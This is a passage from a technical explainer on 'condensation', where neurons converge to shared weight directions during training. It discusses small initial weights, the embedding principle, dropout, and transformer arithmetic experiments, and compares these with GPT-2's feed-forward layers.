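The simplest case to follow is a network with one output, in which each neuron contributes a tanh(w · x), where a is now its single output weight. The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and close to zero it is almost a straight line, tanh(z) ≈ z. If all the starting weights are tiny, the network's output is also close to zero, so its error on each example is nearly the same as the target. With a squared-error loss and small steps, each neuron then changes at the rates

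dw/dt = a v

da/dt = w · v

up to a constant, where v is the average of the target times x. The vector v is the same for every neuron. The part of w that lies along v makes a grow, and a makes that part of w grow, so both increase exponentially. The rest of w doesn't change. Eventually every neuron's input weights point almost exactly along v or −v, and which of the two depends on its starting values.

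This takes a lot of growth in a high-dimensional space. In 768 dimensions, the part of a random vector along v is typically about 1/28 of the vector's length. That part has to grow about 28 times before two neurons on the same side have a cosine of 0.5, and about 280 times for 0.99. If the starting weights are tiny, it can grow that much before the network's output is large enough to change the errors. With larger starting weights, the output affects the errors much sooner, so v changes and the neurons start to receive different signals.

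Xu and colleagues give a more general reason: all the neurons in a layer follow the same equation. If the equation has fewer stable points than the layer has neurons, many neurons will move toward the same point. The shape of the activation function near zero affects how many directions the neurons settle into. Their experiments suggest at most two for functions that pass through zero with a nonzero slope, such as tanh. When they multiplied tanh by its input, which makes the slope at zero vanish, the neurons gathered in two pairs of opposite directions.

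#### How a wide network contains narrower ones

Training can also slow down near condensed states because of the structure of the loss. Suppose a narrow network is at a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and one of its neurons is split into two. Both new neurons keep the original's input weights and bias, and its output weights p are divided into λp and (1 − λ)p, so the wider network computes the same function. The gradient for each new neuron's output weights is the same as the original's. The gradients for the input weights and bias are the original's multiplied by λ for the first neuron and by 1 − λ for the second. Since the original gradients are zero, the wider network is at a critical point too.

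Xu and colleagues describe this as an embedding principle: the loss landscape of a wide network contains every critical point of the narrower ones. (They require only that the two sets of output weights add up to the original ones. With several outputs, that isn't quite enough. Both sets must also be multiples of p, or the gradients for the input weights may not be zero.)

Such a point can be a local minimum for the narrow network but a saddle point for the wide one, because splitting a neuron never reduces the number of directions in which the loss curves downwards and can add some. The wide network's loss can then fall as the two neurons separate. This fits the growth in the number of groups during training, and it suggests that near-copies can be a temporary stage when a network still has more to learn.

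#### Dropout on hidden units

Condensation can also happen without small starting weights. Xu and colleagues report that networks with 1,000 tanh neurons per hidden layer condensed from normal starting weights when trained with dropout on the hidden neurons. These networks also reached a low loss faster than networks with small starting weights.

GPT-2's feed-forward layers don't have this kind of dropout. On each input, the variance it adds is proportional to the sum of the neurons' squared contributions. One neuron contributing 4 units gives a sum of 16, while four neurons contributing 1 unit each give a sum of 4. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when every neuron contributes the same amount on every input, which would make them all functionally identical. A network with a complicated function to learn can't make all its neurons identical, but it can form groups of identical neurons.

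Hidden-unit dropout also keeps neurons from staying exact copies, because it usually drops different neurons at each step and so gives two identical neurons different updates. The updates push the neurons towards similarity on average, but individual steps keep moving them slightly apart.

#### Outputs can cluster more clearly than weights

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows the limits of weight cosines even when condensation clearly happens. They trained a small network with one convolutional layer to recognise handwritten digits, starting from extremely small weights. The layer had 32 channels, each with a 3 × 3 grid of weights. At the start, the cosines between the channels' weights showed no groups. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the channels' weights had clustered around two opposite directions.

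The researchers then compared the channels' outputs over all 70,000 training and test images and found that the outputs clustered more clearly than the weights. Uneven input variance would produce this pattern. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are often similar, so filters with somewhat different weights can give almost the same output. Xu and colleagues don't test that explanation. Individual cosines are also less informative here than in GPT-2, because cosines between random vectors of nine numbers have a standard deviation of 0.33.

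They also found condensation in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Both the weights and the outputs of the last convolutional layer formed groups, but the first layer showed much less grouping. Condensation can therefore vary a lot between layers of the same network.

#### Transformers with small starting weights

Most of the evidence from transformers comes from arithmetic tasks. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), four special tokens stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. The model sees a number followed by two of these tokens and must apply both operations. Fourteen of the 16 ordered pairs had correct answers in training. For "subtract 2, then subtract 8", the training data gave the original number minus 6 instead of minus 10. The researchers left the reverse order out of training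 to test how the model would handle it.

Models with small starting weights tended to correctly subtract 10, which suggests that they had learned the separate operations. Models with larger starting weights tended to subtract 6, copying the answer for the other order. Zhang and colleagues report that weights condensed in a few directions in the models with small starting weights, but not noticeably in those with larger ones.

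Xu and colleagues show the weight cosines for three models from this line of work, whose starting weights have a standard deviation of 1/m^γ, where m is the layer's width and γ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. For a width of 768, the standard deviations would be 0.26, 0.036 and 0.005. Condensation becomes more pronounced as γ rises and the starting weights get smaller.

However, these cosines come from the query weights of the first attention layer, not from feed-forward neurons. Each column of the query matrix produces one coordinate of a token's query vector, with no activation function afterwards. Attention then takes dot products between that vector and the key vectors of other tokens. Applying the same rotation to the queries and keys leaves these dot products unchanged but can change the cosines between columns. For example, two perpendicular columns of lengths 3 and 1 have a cosine of 0.8 after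 a 45-degree rotation. The plots suggest that the query matrix becomes simpler, but they don't show that the feed-forward layers contain duplicates.

### How ordinary language models differ

The scale of the starting weights is the clearest difference. Xu and colleagues describe a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks whose width m grows without limit and whose weights in both layers start with a standard deviation of 1/m^γ. When γ is below 0.5, the input weights barely move relative to their starting size, so they keep nearly random directions. When γ is above 0.5, they move by many times their starting size, and condensation becomes possible. Xu and colleagues say standard schemes use γ = 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover that value, so we can't use it to predict what happens with standard starting weights. A transformer is also very different from a two-layer network.

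Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, find that transformers often need starting weights much smaller than the default to handle new combinations of operations. Strong weight decay also helps. The models that handled new combinations best were also the condensed ones, so default settings probably produce less condensation on these tasks.

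Dropout is another difference, since neither GPT-2 nor Pythia-160M had the kind that makes hidden neurons more alike.

The task probably also matters. Most of the clearest examples involve wide networks learning something fairly simple, such as a curve, handwritten digits or four arithmetic operations, for which a few groups of neurons are enough. A language model has to predict varied text with a limited number of neurons, so separating two near-copies is more likely to lower its loss. Chen and colleagues' image classifiers are a partial exception, because they were standard-sized networks with a harder task, but they were also trained with SGD at high learning rates for many passes over a small set of images.

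None of these experiments changes one condition at a time in a language model while measuring its feed-forward neurons. You could train several small models on the same text, varying either γ or where dropout is applied (the activations, the layer's output or nowhere). Comparing nearest-neighbour cosines at regular checkpoints would show whether near-copies form early and later separate, or never form.
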